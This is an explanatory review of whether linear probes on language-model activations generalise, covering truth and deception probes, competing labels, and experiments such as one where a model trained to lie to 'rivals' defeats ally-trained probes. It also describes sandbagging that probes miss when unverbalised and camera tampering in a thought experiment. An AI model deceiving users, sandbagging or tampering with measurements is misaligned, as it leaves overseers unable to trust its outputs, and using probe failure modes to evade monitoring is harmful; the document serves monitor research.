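# Do linear probes on a language model's activations generalise as intended?

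## What a linear probe is and what it means to generalise as intended

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations while the network stays fixed. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. A probe on a language model might take the activations for a sentence and return a score for whether the sentence is true, or for whether the model is deceiving its user. Probes take little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway, and they often classify almost perfectly on data that resemble their training data. Researchers disagree about how well probes do on other data, partly because "doing well" can mean more than one thing.

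Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks to measure how well that layer's features separated the classes. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without affecting what they measure.

### Activations and the residual stream

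A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes an output and adds it back, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. Layers also copy information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector at a full stop can hold information about the whole sentence. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

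Anyone who trains a probe therefore has to pick a layer and a token position. To choose these, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran a model on a false statement, replaced single activations with those from a matching true statement, and recorded which replacements moved the model's answer towards "true". In LLaMA-2-13B, one influential group of activations was at the statement's last token and the punctuation after it, so they used the activations at the punctuation mark in layer 15. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a probe on every layer instead. They recommend the earliest layer whose improvement over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's, because probes on middle layers tended to generalise better than probes on late ones.

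### From activations to a score

The probe's formula is short:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h multiplied by the matching entry of w. If h had only three entries, say (2, −1, 0.5), and w were (1, 0.5, −2) with b = 0.3, the score would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. With a threshold at zero, the probe would classify this statement as true. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, at right angles to w. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is one of several papers that call w a "truth direction", a convenient name that is accurate only if the probe has found truth.

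There are two common ways to find w from labelled examples. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability using the function 1/(1 + e^−s), and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. The other method sets w to the difference between the average activation of the true statements and that of the false ones, which requires no optimisation.

Logistic regression and the difference of averages can return different directions on the same data, even when the labels are perfect. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature, which helps on the training data but moves w off the truth direction. The difference of averages stays on the truth direction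 because the unrelated feature varies in the same way in both classes and cancels out. For normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix Σ, they prove that logistic regression gives the difference of averages multiplied by Σ⁻¹, so the two methods differ only by that factor.

Many methods use contrast pairs. A contrast pair consists of two copies of the same text with opposite answers appended: "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes", and the same question followed by "No". Exactly one of the two is correct. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used such pairs to do without labels altogether. Their Contrast-Consistent Search first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" copy and the average "No" activation from every "No" copy, in order to remove the trivial difference in the last word. It then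 looks for a probe whose probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two copies make this quantity small:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards probabilities that add up to one, as those of a statement and its negation should. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to decide that separately. Contrast pairs also work with labels. Mallen and colleagues concatenated the two activation vectors of each pair and ran ordinary logistic regression on the result.

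### AUROC and thresholds

Most of the literature reports a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.2, and two false statements scores of 0.3 and −1.5. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, all except −0.2 against 0.3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe scores negative examples above positive ones more often than the reverse.

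AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. Suppose that on longer documents every score in the example rises by 3. The order is the same and the AUROC is still 0.83, but a threshold of zero now labels all five statements true. Choosing a new threshold requires labelled examples from the longer documents, which may not be available. Mallen and colleagues raise this point about a related detector, which they fitted on easy examples and then used on hard ones.

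Another difficulty is that even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for a deception probe. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat data, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. If one response in ten thousand were deceptive, a million responses would contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judge current performance insufficient for a robust defence.

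### Presence, readability and generalisation

People often confuse three questions about a property such as truth: whether the activations contain information about it, whether a linear probe can extract that information, and whether a probe trained on the available labels will still extract it on other data.

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information being present and being readable with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of it, which is the file's raw bytes written out as characters. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a network's later layers can't add information about the input that earlier layers lost, but they can make the remaining information easier to read linearly. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% on the raw image to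 31% at the last block of layers.

To measure how readable the correct answer is in a set of data, researchers train a probe, called a ceiling probe, on correct labels from that same set. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. On the hard questions, ceiling probes reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's, so the correct answer was almost as readable when the model gave a wrong one. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts might still fail to find the correct answer in Bob's.

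The distinction matters when interpreting a probe's failure. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using three deception datasets held out from training. Probes restricted to a few of the main directions of variation in the training data did almost as well on these datasets as probes trained on them directly. If an ordinary probe does badly in such a case, the information was present and linearly readable, but training picked out the wrong direction. The dispute about probes is mainly about generalisation in this sense, which assumes that the information is present and readable.

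### Intended and competing labels

Suppose someone trains a probe on statements that people can easily check, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". The intended label, meaning the property the probe is supposed to detect, is truth. But people also believe all the true statements in such a set and disbelieve all the false ones, so "what people believe" is a competing label, a different property that agrees with the intended one throughout the training data. The probe may track either label or a mixture of the two. More data of the same sort will not help, but a conflict example, on which the two labels differ, would. One such example is "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which is false but widely believed.

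Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they chose simple and uncontroversial statements. They did separate truth from one other label, the probability of the text. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". The negated statements therefore include many examples where truth and probability disagree, but none where truth and common belief disagree. A dataset can rule out another label only if it includes examples where that label and truth disagree, whether its makers included them deliberately or by chance.

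Competing labels can be much more ordinary than human belief. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports results for probes meant to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Their AUROC was 0.89 when the text could contain passages that revealed the sandbagging, such as instructions or written-out reasoning, and 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without putting it into words. The comparison changes the model as well as the text, so it does not fully isolate the effect of the text, but it suggests that the probes had largely been detecting whether the text mentions sandbagging.

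Conflict examples also change what an AUROC means. When there are only two classes, the competing label on a conflict example is the opposite of the intended one. Mallen and colleagues therefore computed AUROC only over questions on which Alice's and Bob's answers differ. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the correct answers completely, and 0 means that it follows Bob's mistakes completely. On a mixed test set, the two kinds of probe can score almost the same. If 20 of 1,000 test statements are conflict examples, a probe that tracks popular belief perfectly is still 98% accurate on truth, and most people would attribute the remaining 2% to noise.

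### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem is most serious where nobody can supply the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that a language model's output can be false even if the model has the relevant information, because training on human text may teach it common misconceptions and training on human approval may reward errors that the raters cannot detect. Eliciting latent knowledge means trying to find out what a model knows when its output cannot be trusted.

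Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault to protect a diamond, and it chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions might keep the diamond safe, but others might tamper with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe, a case of what researchers now call measurement tampering. To predict the picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose training a second component, a "reporter", that uses the system's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A linear probe is about the simplest reporter one could build.

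People can label only the situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on those. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reports what the system has inferred about the diamond, and the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers, and so have the same training loss, as long as the person is right in every training situation. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

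Ordinary test accuracy does not distinguish the translator from the simulator. It is usually measured on held-out examples, which come from the same understandable situations as the training examples and carry the same human labels, so both would score well. The two give different answers only where the person is fooled, and nobody has correct labels for those cases. Experimenters get round this by using questions whose answers they know and withholding some of those answers from the probe. Mallen and colleagues identify two changes between training and use that such experiments should imitate: from questions that are easy for people to questions that are hard, and from cases in which the model's output is truthful to cases in which it is not. They also note that a probe need not beat other sources of information to be useful, provided that its errors differ from the errors of those sources.

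### Two readings of the claim

A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the examples a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. The claim that probes do not generalise can mean that they often fail under distribution shift, whatever the shift. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes meant to catch misuse of Google's Gemini models had trouble when inputs went from short to long. The claim can also mean, more narrowly, that probes fail when several ways of classifying new examples fit the training labels and the probes' makers want a particular one.

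Evidence for the broad claim is not necessarily evidence for the narrow one. A probe may do badly on long inputs because its scores drift or grow noisy, without tracking any rival property. Such a probe might still track truth whenever truth and popular belief diverge, and developers who can label long inputs can retrain it. A probe could also keep an AUROC of 0.99 across a dozen new topics and formats, then fall well below 0.5 on false but widely believed statements, if none of the dozen contained any.

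## Why the training labels may not settle what a probe measures

If truth and popular belief agree on every training statement, labelling the statements by truth gives the same labels as labelling them by belief. Any training method that uses only activations and labels will therefore produce the same probe either way, and the training data give no reason to call it a truth probe rather than a belief probe. This applies to any classifier, not just linear ones.

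The probe will still score a statement that is false but widely believed. That score depends on the activations and on the training method, which picks one of the many directions that fit the training labels. Common methods tend to favour the more salient property, meaning the one that accounts for more of the variation in the activations.

### A worked example with two features

Let truth t be +1 or −1 for each statement, and let a competing label c also be +1 or −1. Suppose that an activation has only two entries:

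h = (a·t + ε₁, b·c + ε₂)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, normally distributed noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers a and b set how salient truth and the competing label are.

Train a probe on statements where t = c. The average activation is (a, b) for true statements and (−a, −b) for false ones, so the difference of averages points along (a, b). Logistic regression gives the same direction, because the noise is equally large in every direction. The score, leaving out the bias, is therefore

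s = a(a·t + ε₁) + b(b·c + ε₂) = a²t + b²c + aε₁ + bε₂

To find the AUROC, take the gap between the scores of a random true statement and a random false one. On data like the training data, true statements score a² + b² on average and false ones score minus that, so the average gap is 2(a² + b²). Each score has noise of variance a² + b², so the gap has variance 2(a² + b²). Dividing the average gap by its standard deviation gives

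AUROC on similar data = Φ(√(2(a² + b²)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a = 1 and b = 1.5 this is Φ(2.55), or about 0.995.

On conflict examples c = −t, so a true statement scores a² − b² on average. The noise is the same as before, which gives

AUROC on conflict examples = Φ(√2·(a² − b²)/√(a² + b²))

With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the AUROC on conflict examples is Φ(−0.98), or about 0.16, so the probe ranks most pairs of them the wrong way round. Swapping the two values gives Φ(0.98), or about 0.84. The AUROC on similar data is 0.995 in both cases because it depends only on the sum a² + b². A researcher who tested only on similar data could therefore not tell the two cases apart, even though the probe follows truth in one and the competing label in the other. In this example, the probe ranks conflict examples better than chance exactly when a is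 greater than b.

If the probe is instead trained on data where t and c are independent, half of the statements are conflict examples, and the competing label averages out within each class. The class averages become (a, 0) and (−a, 0), and w is proportional to (1, 0). Since the probe does not use the second entry, its AUROC is Φ(√2·a) on every kind of data, which is about 0.92 for a = 1.

Removing the ambiguity raises the AUROC on conflict examples from 0.16 to 0.92 but lowers it on the original data from 0.995 to 0.92. The second entry is good evidence about truth wherever t and c agree, so this loss is real. A developer who chose between the two probes by their performance on data like the original training set would choose the one that fails on conflict examples.

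A few conflict examples in the training set may not be enough. If a fraction q of the training examples are conflict examples, the difference of averages points along (a, (1 − 2q)b). With a = 1 and b = 1.5, a probe along this direction ranks conflict examples better than chance only when q is above about 0.28. Logistic regression needs fewer conflict examples, because it gives less weight to an entry that varies a lot within each class.

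### Jayabahu's ally and rival game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates this kind of ambiguity in real language models. In each trial, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns the letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so neither letter has a fixed meaning.

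The intended label is the secret bit, and the competing label is the prescribed answer, the bit that the rules of the game require the model to report. The two labels are identical on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial. Jayabahu calls complete agreement on the training data "perfect aliasing", and proves that the AUROCs for the two labels on rival trials must then sum to one, if ties count as half. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on ally trials have the same activations and labels, so they are the same probe and give the same scores. On rival trials, every example that is positive for truth is negative for the prescribed answer, and vice versa, so whenever the probe ranks a pair of examples correctly for one label, it ranks that pair incorrectly for the other. Likewise, in the worked example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.16 for truth on conflict examples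 has an AUROC of 0.84 for the competing label.

For the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial he evaluated. He then trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the end of the prompt. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials alone had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on held-out rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs of the model. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

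The 1.000 shows that the bit was still linearly readable, although a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. By the sum rule, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The experiment does not show whether that probe tracked what the rules prescribed or what the model was about to say, because the two are the same when the model makes no errors.

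The same probes did well at earlier layers. In the first training run, the AUROC of the ally-only probe fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. This may be because the prescribed answer becomes more salient as the model gets closer to producing it, but Jayabahu did not measure salience.

A probe can still track the truth when its training labels are ambiguous. In two other models, a Llama and a Mistral, reinforcement learning produced a policy of telling allies the truth and giving every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes trained on ally trials from these models detected the truth on rival trials with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969, even though the truth and the prescribed answer were just as indistinguishable in their training data. Jayabahu tried to predict which probes would fail from how often a model lied and how confident it was in its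 answers, but neither measure ranked the models' results correctly.

Another of his experiments used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 15 versions of the system prompt that told it how to treat rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt and applied this "frozen" probe unchanged to the 14 other prompts. He also trained a new probe on ally trials under each of those prompts. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one prompt, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly but ranked the same rival trials in nearly opposite orders, with AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986, so the ally labels did not determine how a probe would rank the rival trials.

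The comparison also matters for anyone who tracks a probe's score across prompts or training checkpoints. Under two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals almost equally often, in 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Much of that difference must come from the probes, because the frozen probe's score varied so little across the prompts. However, freezing a probe does not always solve this problem. When Jayabahu froze a probe trained on both kinds of trial and tested it on a variant of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on that variant reached 1.000.

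The most important limit, in Jayabahu's view, is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may simply read a copy of the prompt. He meant to address this with the variant in which the model infers the bit. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and a rule that sets the bit according to which is shorter. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model that Jayabahu tested lied reliably about an inferred bit, so he could not reproduce the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 with inferred bits.

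In the main experiment, the successful probe also had more training examples than the other probe (about 700 against about 350), and some of its examples were rival trials with correct labels. Jayabahu did not compare the probes using equal amounts of data, so the results show that the bit was readable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. He also did not keep the successful probe's AUROC on held-out ally trials. All the main results come from a single game with one-token answers. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying would have no labelled rival trials to add to the training data.

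### When truth alone would fit the training data

When b is larger than a in the worked example, the competing label is more salient than truth, and its entry also predicts the training labels better, with an AUROC of 0.98 by itself against 0.92 for the truth entry. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) draws this distinction between a feature's "availability", which is how easily a model can extract and use it, and its "predictivity", which is its value as evidence. If truth alone classified every training example perfectly, the competing label would add nothing, so one might hope that a probe would ignore it.

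Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this hope can fail. Their result concerns the max-margin classifier. When one hyperplane can separate two classes perfectly, many others usually can too, and the max-margin classifier is the one farthest from its nearest training example. Logistic regression converges to the same direction on such data if gradient descent runs for long enough. Perfect separation is common because activations often have many more entries than there are training examples. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), for instance, logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested.

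Kumar and colleagues assume that some entries of the activation encode the intended concept and others encode the correlated feature, and that the intended concept's entries are enough to classify every training example. They take the best probe that uses only those entries and look at the training examples nearest to its boundary. If the correlated feature alone can classify those examples, the max-margin probe on the full activation must give it some weight.

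The proof tilts the probe slightly towards the correlated feature. Tilting by an angle θ multiplies the intended concept's contribution by cos θ, which is about 1 − θ²/2, and adds a contribution from the correlated feature proportional to sin θ, which is about θ. For a small enough angle the gain is larger than the loss, so the nearest examples move further from the boundary. The other examples started further away, and a small enough tilt keeps them outside the new margin. A probe that ignores the correlated feature therefore can't have the largest margin. If the competing label agrees with truth on the whole training set and is itself linearly readable, the condition on the nearest examples always holds.

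The theorem shows only that the weight on popular belief is not zero, and a small weight might hardly affect how the probe ranks conflict examples. Kumar and colleagues did find large effects in their experiments on concept removal, which trains a probe for an unwanted concept and deletes the direction it finds from the activations. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so removal should have left them unchanged. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the unwanted concept. Repeated removal reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever concept and task were correlated in the data, because the probes had picked up features that the task needed.

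Conflict examples in the training set can prevent this, at least in simple cases. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider noiseless activations (t, B·c), which take only four values. To classify all four with a margin of at least 1, the weights must satisfy w₁ − B|w₂| ≥ 1. The shortest such vector is (1, 0), so the max-margin probe ignores c however large B is and however rare the conflict examples are. Without conflict examples, the same method gives weights proportional to (1, B). This is the direction (a, b) from the worked example, and it misclassifies every conflict example if B is greater than 1.

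Real activations have many more than two entries, and the extra entries can undo this protection. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added 298 entries of noise to a similar model. The competing label had ten times the scale of the intended one and agreed with it on about 90% of 1,000 training examples. A linear classifier got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of examples in a test set where the two labels agreed only 10% of the time. It had used the competing label for the training examples where the labels agreed, and memorised the hundred or so where they conflicted from their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability if the competing feature's scale is large enough, conflicting examples make up less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough noise entries.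 It can happen even with fewer entries than training examples.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain in general terms why scale matters. Let λₖ be the variance of the activations along their k-th principal direction, and let vₖ be the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. A max-margin probe, or one trained with the usual penalty on large weights, then tries to keep this sum small:

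Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ

For the same influence on the score, a direction with variance 100 incurs a hundredth of the penalty that a direction with variance 1 does. Whitening the activations before training, which means rescaling them so that every λₖ equals 1, removes this difference. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds are correlated with the species, whitening raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. On the sentence-contradiction task, where the competing feature is again the presence of negation words, it had no significant effect. Holstege and colleagues point out that whitening helps only if the high-variance features are the unwanted ones.

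Whitening makes much better use of a few conflict examples, but it can't resolve the ambiguity when there are none. In the worked example with t = c, it leaves the probe's direction at (a, b). Holstege and colleagues also derive a formula for simulated data in which both features are equally noisy relative to their size. With 10% conflict examples and little noise, the formula gives the intended feature a contribution of 0.97 and the competing one 0.02, whatever the competing feature's scale. As the share of conflict examples falls to zero, the two contributions become equal and cancel on conflict examples, so the probe performs at chance on them.

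The strength of the penalty on large weights also affects how much a probe relies on a competing feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression in which the label depends only on the intended feature, plus noise. If the training examples outnumber the entries and no competing feature is fully determined by the others, regression without a penalty has zero expected reliance on the competing feature. Adding a penalty introduces some reliance, and the penalty that minimises error on new data of the same kind lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. Tuning a probe in the ordinary way, on held-out data like the training data, will therefore tend to select a penalty that makes the probe rely on the competing feature. This is the same trade-off as in the worked example, in a setting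 where the competing feature carries no extra information about the label.

### How salient truth is in real models

None of these theorems determines a and b for a real language model. The worked example gives 0.16 or 0.84 depending on which number is larger, and only measurement can show which case applies to truth and popular belief in a particular model.

Some measurements suggest that truth is often far from the most prominent property in a model's activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe's truth direction at layer 25 of a model accounted for about 1% or less of the variance on three of five tasks, while the direction with the most variance at right angles to it accounted for between 28% and 36%. The truth direction accounted for 17% on a fourth task, compared with 29% for the other direction, and 14% on the fifth, compared with 9%. In *Truth is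 Universal* (2024), the two main directions for truth in affirmative and negated statements together accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

These figures can't simply be substituted for a and b. The largest other direction might reflect a statement's topic or length, and if those are unrelated to the training labels, that direction can't fit the labels in place of truth, however much variance it explains. A popular-belief direction could explain much less variance than that and still explain more than truth does. The share of variance along a truth direction also depends on which statements the researchers chose, since a narrow set about one topic varies less in other ways.

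Salience also depends on the prompt. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) measures the salience of truth as the variance along the difference of averages, divided by the total variance. Adding a suitable prompt made truth more salient on all six datasets studied, enough that the two directions of greatest variation separated true statements from false ones. The same statements could therefore have a < b under one prompt and a > b under another. Predicting what a given probe will do would require comparing the salience of truth with that of a specific competing label on the same statements, under the same prompt, at the layer and token position that the probe reads.

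## Transfer between different kinds of true and false statement

Researchers often test a truth probe by training it on one set of statements, such as claims about cities, and trying it on another, such as comparisons of numbers. This can show that the probe has learned a competing label instead of truth only if the second set contains statements on which the two labels differ.

### The dispute over negation

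Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth classifier in 2023, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Truth is Universal*, they gave a model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and recorded its activations at one layer. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that is not linear, to predict from these activations whether each statement was true.

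In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that these classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark note similar trouble with the unsupervised probes of Burns and colleagues. Negation is a harder test than it looks because it changes whether a statement is true without changing which names it links. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but both link the same two closely associated names. In affirmative statements, close association is a competing label that a probe could learn instead of truth, and the negated versions are conflict examples because the two labels disagree on them.

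Marks and Tegmark looked for such competing features by plotting activations along the two directions in which they varied most. They used two sets of statements about numbers, of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two sets. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction for both sets.

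In their explanation, as in the worked example with a and b, one feature agrees with truth in both sets, while another agrees with it in one set but is reversed in the other. The two sets line up if the first feature is more salient, but not if the second is. If this is right, training on statements together with their opposites should help, because the second feature then stops predicting the label.

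Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements and their opposites improved transfer. Probes trained on cities and negated cities transferred better on average than probes trained on cities alone, but most of that gain was on other negated statements, so the probes may only have learned to handle "not". The number comparisons are better evidence, because adding "smaller than" to "larger than" improved transfer to datasets with a very different structure. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", whichever training method was used. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text. These did worse than chance on datasets where the probable statements tend to be false, which suggests that the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility.

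Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a model might come to represent truth linearly. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The model learned to separate true from false statements linearly because doing so helped it predict later words.

### Larger models, logical forms and questions

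*Probing the Geometry of Truth* applies the negation test to newer models. It trains probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tests them on the negated versions of the same statements, counting an AUROC above 0.5 on a topic as success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of that model. The differences between linear probes and a multilayer perceptron became negligible in the more capable models, so the paper attributes the earlier failure to the models rather than the probing method.

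A threshold of 0.5 is low for a detector that people might rely on, but it shows whether truth affects the probe's scores more than association does. Failures are harder to interpret. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may fail on negated ones because the model has no direction that works for both, or because it has such a direction but training found a more salient one. Training on both kinds of statement together would help to distinguish these explanations.

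The same paper trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". All the probes beat chance in Llama-3.1-8B, though they did worse with "or" on three of the topics. They also transferred to multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved the results, and on the exam questions, getting three of the five examples wrong had almost no effect. This suggests that the probes were responding to the final answer, since wrong examples should have affected a probe that tracked the general truthfulness of the prompt.

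Surprisingly, probes trained directly on the exam questions generally had lower AUROCs than those trained on simple statements, so using them as a ceiling underestimated how much was linearly readable. The simple statements may have given a cleaner signal, since the model is more likely to know whether each one is true.

Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions correctly in 55.3% of samples. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones. The probe was a useful filter and needed no labelled trivia answers, but it missed most of the errors.

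A 2024 forum post reported a broader test on a single model, Llama-2-13b-chat. Its author trained about 1,500 probes, using eight methods, ten layers and 18 datasets, and tested each probe on every dataset. To compare results across easy and hard datasets, the author used "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Of the probes from the middle layers onwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe averaged 92.8% and was trained on a dataset about sorting encyclopedia entries by topic.

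Recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better on hard datasets because it does not subtract chance. If the best probe is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, a probe that guesses at random recovers 50/60, or 83%, of that accuracy. The post also tested the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to have plausible but false answers, many of them common misconceptions. Of the probes whose recovered accuracy was above 80%, 94.6% appeared to measure more than how likely a statement was, though many still did worse than asking the model. The author was not confident that TruthfulQA separates truth from what people believe.

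### Falsehoods earlier in a conversation

In most of these tests, the probe reads the activations at the end of the statement it is classifying. But a probe that monitors conversations may have to detect a false statement made several sentences earlier.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 statements on six topics into short dialogues that ended with an assistant making a true or false statement. They then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the statement. Their linear probes used activations at the last token, and they always tested on a topic left out of training. In two models with 8 billion parameters, probes trained on plain statements transferred well to the short dialogues but very poorly to the long ones. Training on short dialogues instead did not solve the problem.

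Ending every dialogue with a fixed sentence asking the model whether the conversation contained a lie greatly improved transfer to long dialogues, but slightly reduced accuracy in some transfers between short ones. As a control, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used a request to count the letters in the conversation. This helped less than the question about lies but more than adding nothing, so part of the benefit came from making all the dialogues end the same way. The remaining benefit suggests that the model could still work out whether the earlier statement was true, and that the question made the result available at the token where the probe is applied.

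The failure on long dialogues supports only the broad claim about distribution shift, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the probe followed a competing label. The good results also depend on subtracting the average activation for each topic and format before scoring. A deployed monitor could not easily do this, because it requires a batch of similar conversations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also wrote the assistant's answers in advance, so the "lies" were false statements the model had not chosen to make.

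### Predicting whether an answer is correct

A related kind of probe predicts whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 of these probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They made the training data progressively less similar to the test data while keeping the training set at 1,800 examples. They found earlier studies hard to compare because no two of the papers they surveyed used the same combination of test datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift between training and test data.

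The results below are the reported prediction-rejection ratios for a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This ratio measures how much the average quality of a set of answers improves as the least certain ones are dropped. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.32 |
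| Several datasets from the same and other tasks, without the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training: the probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

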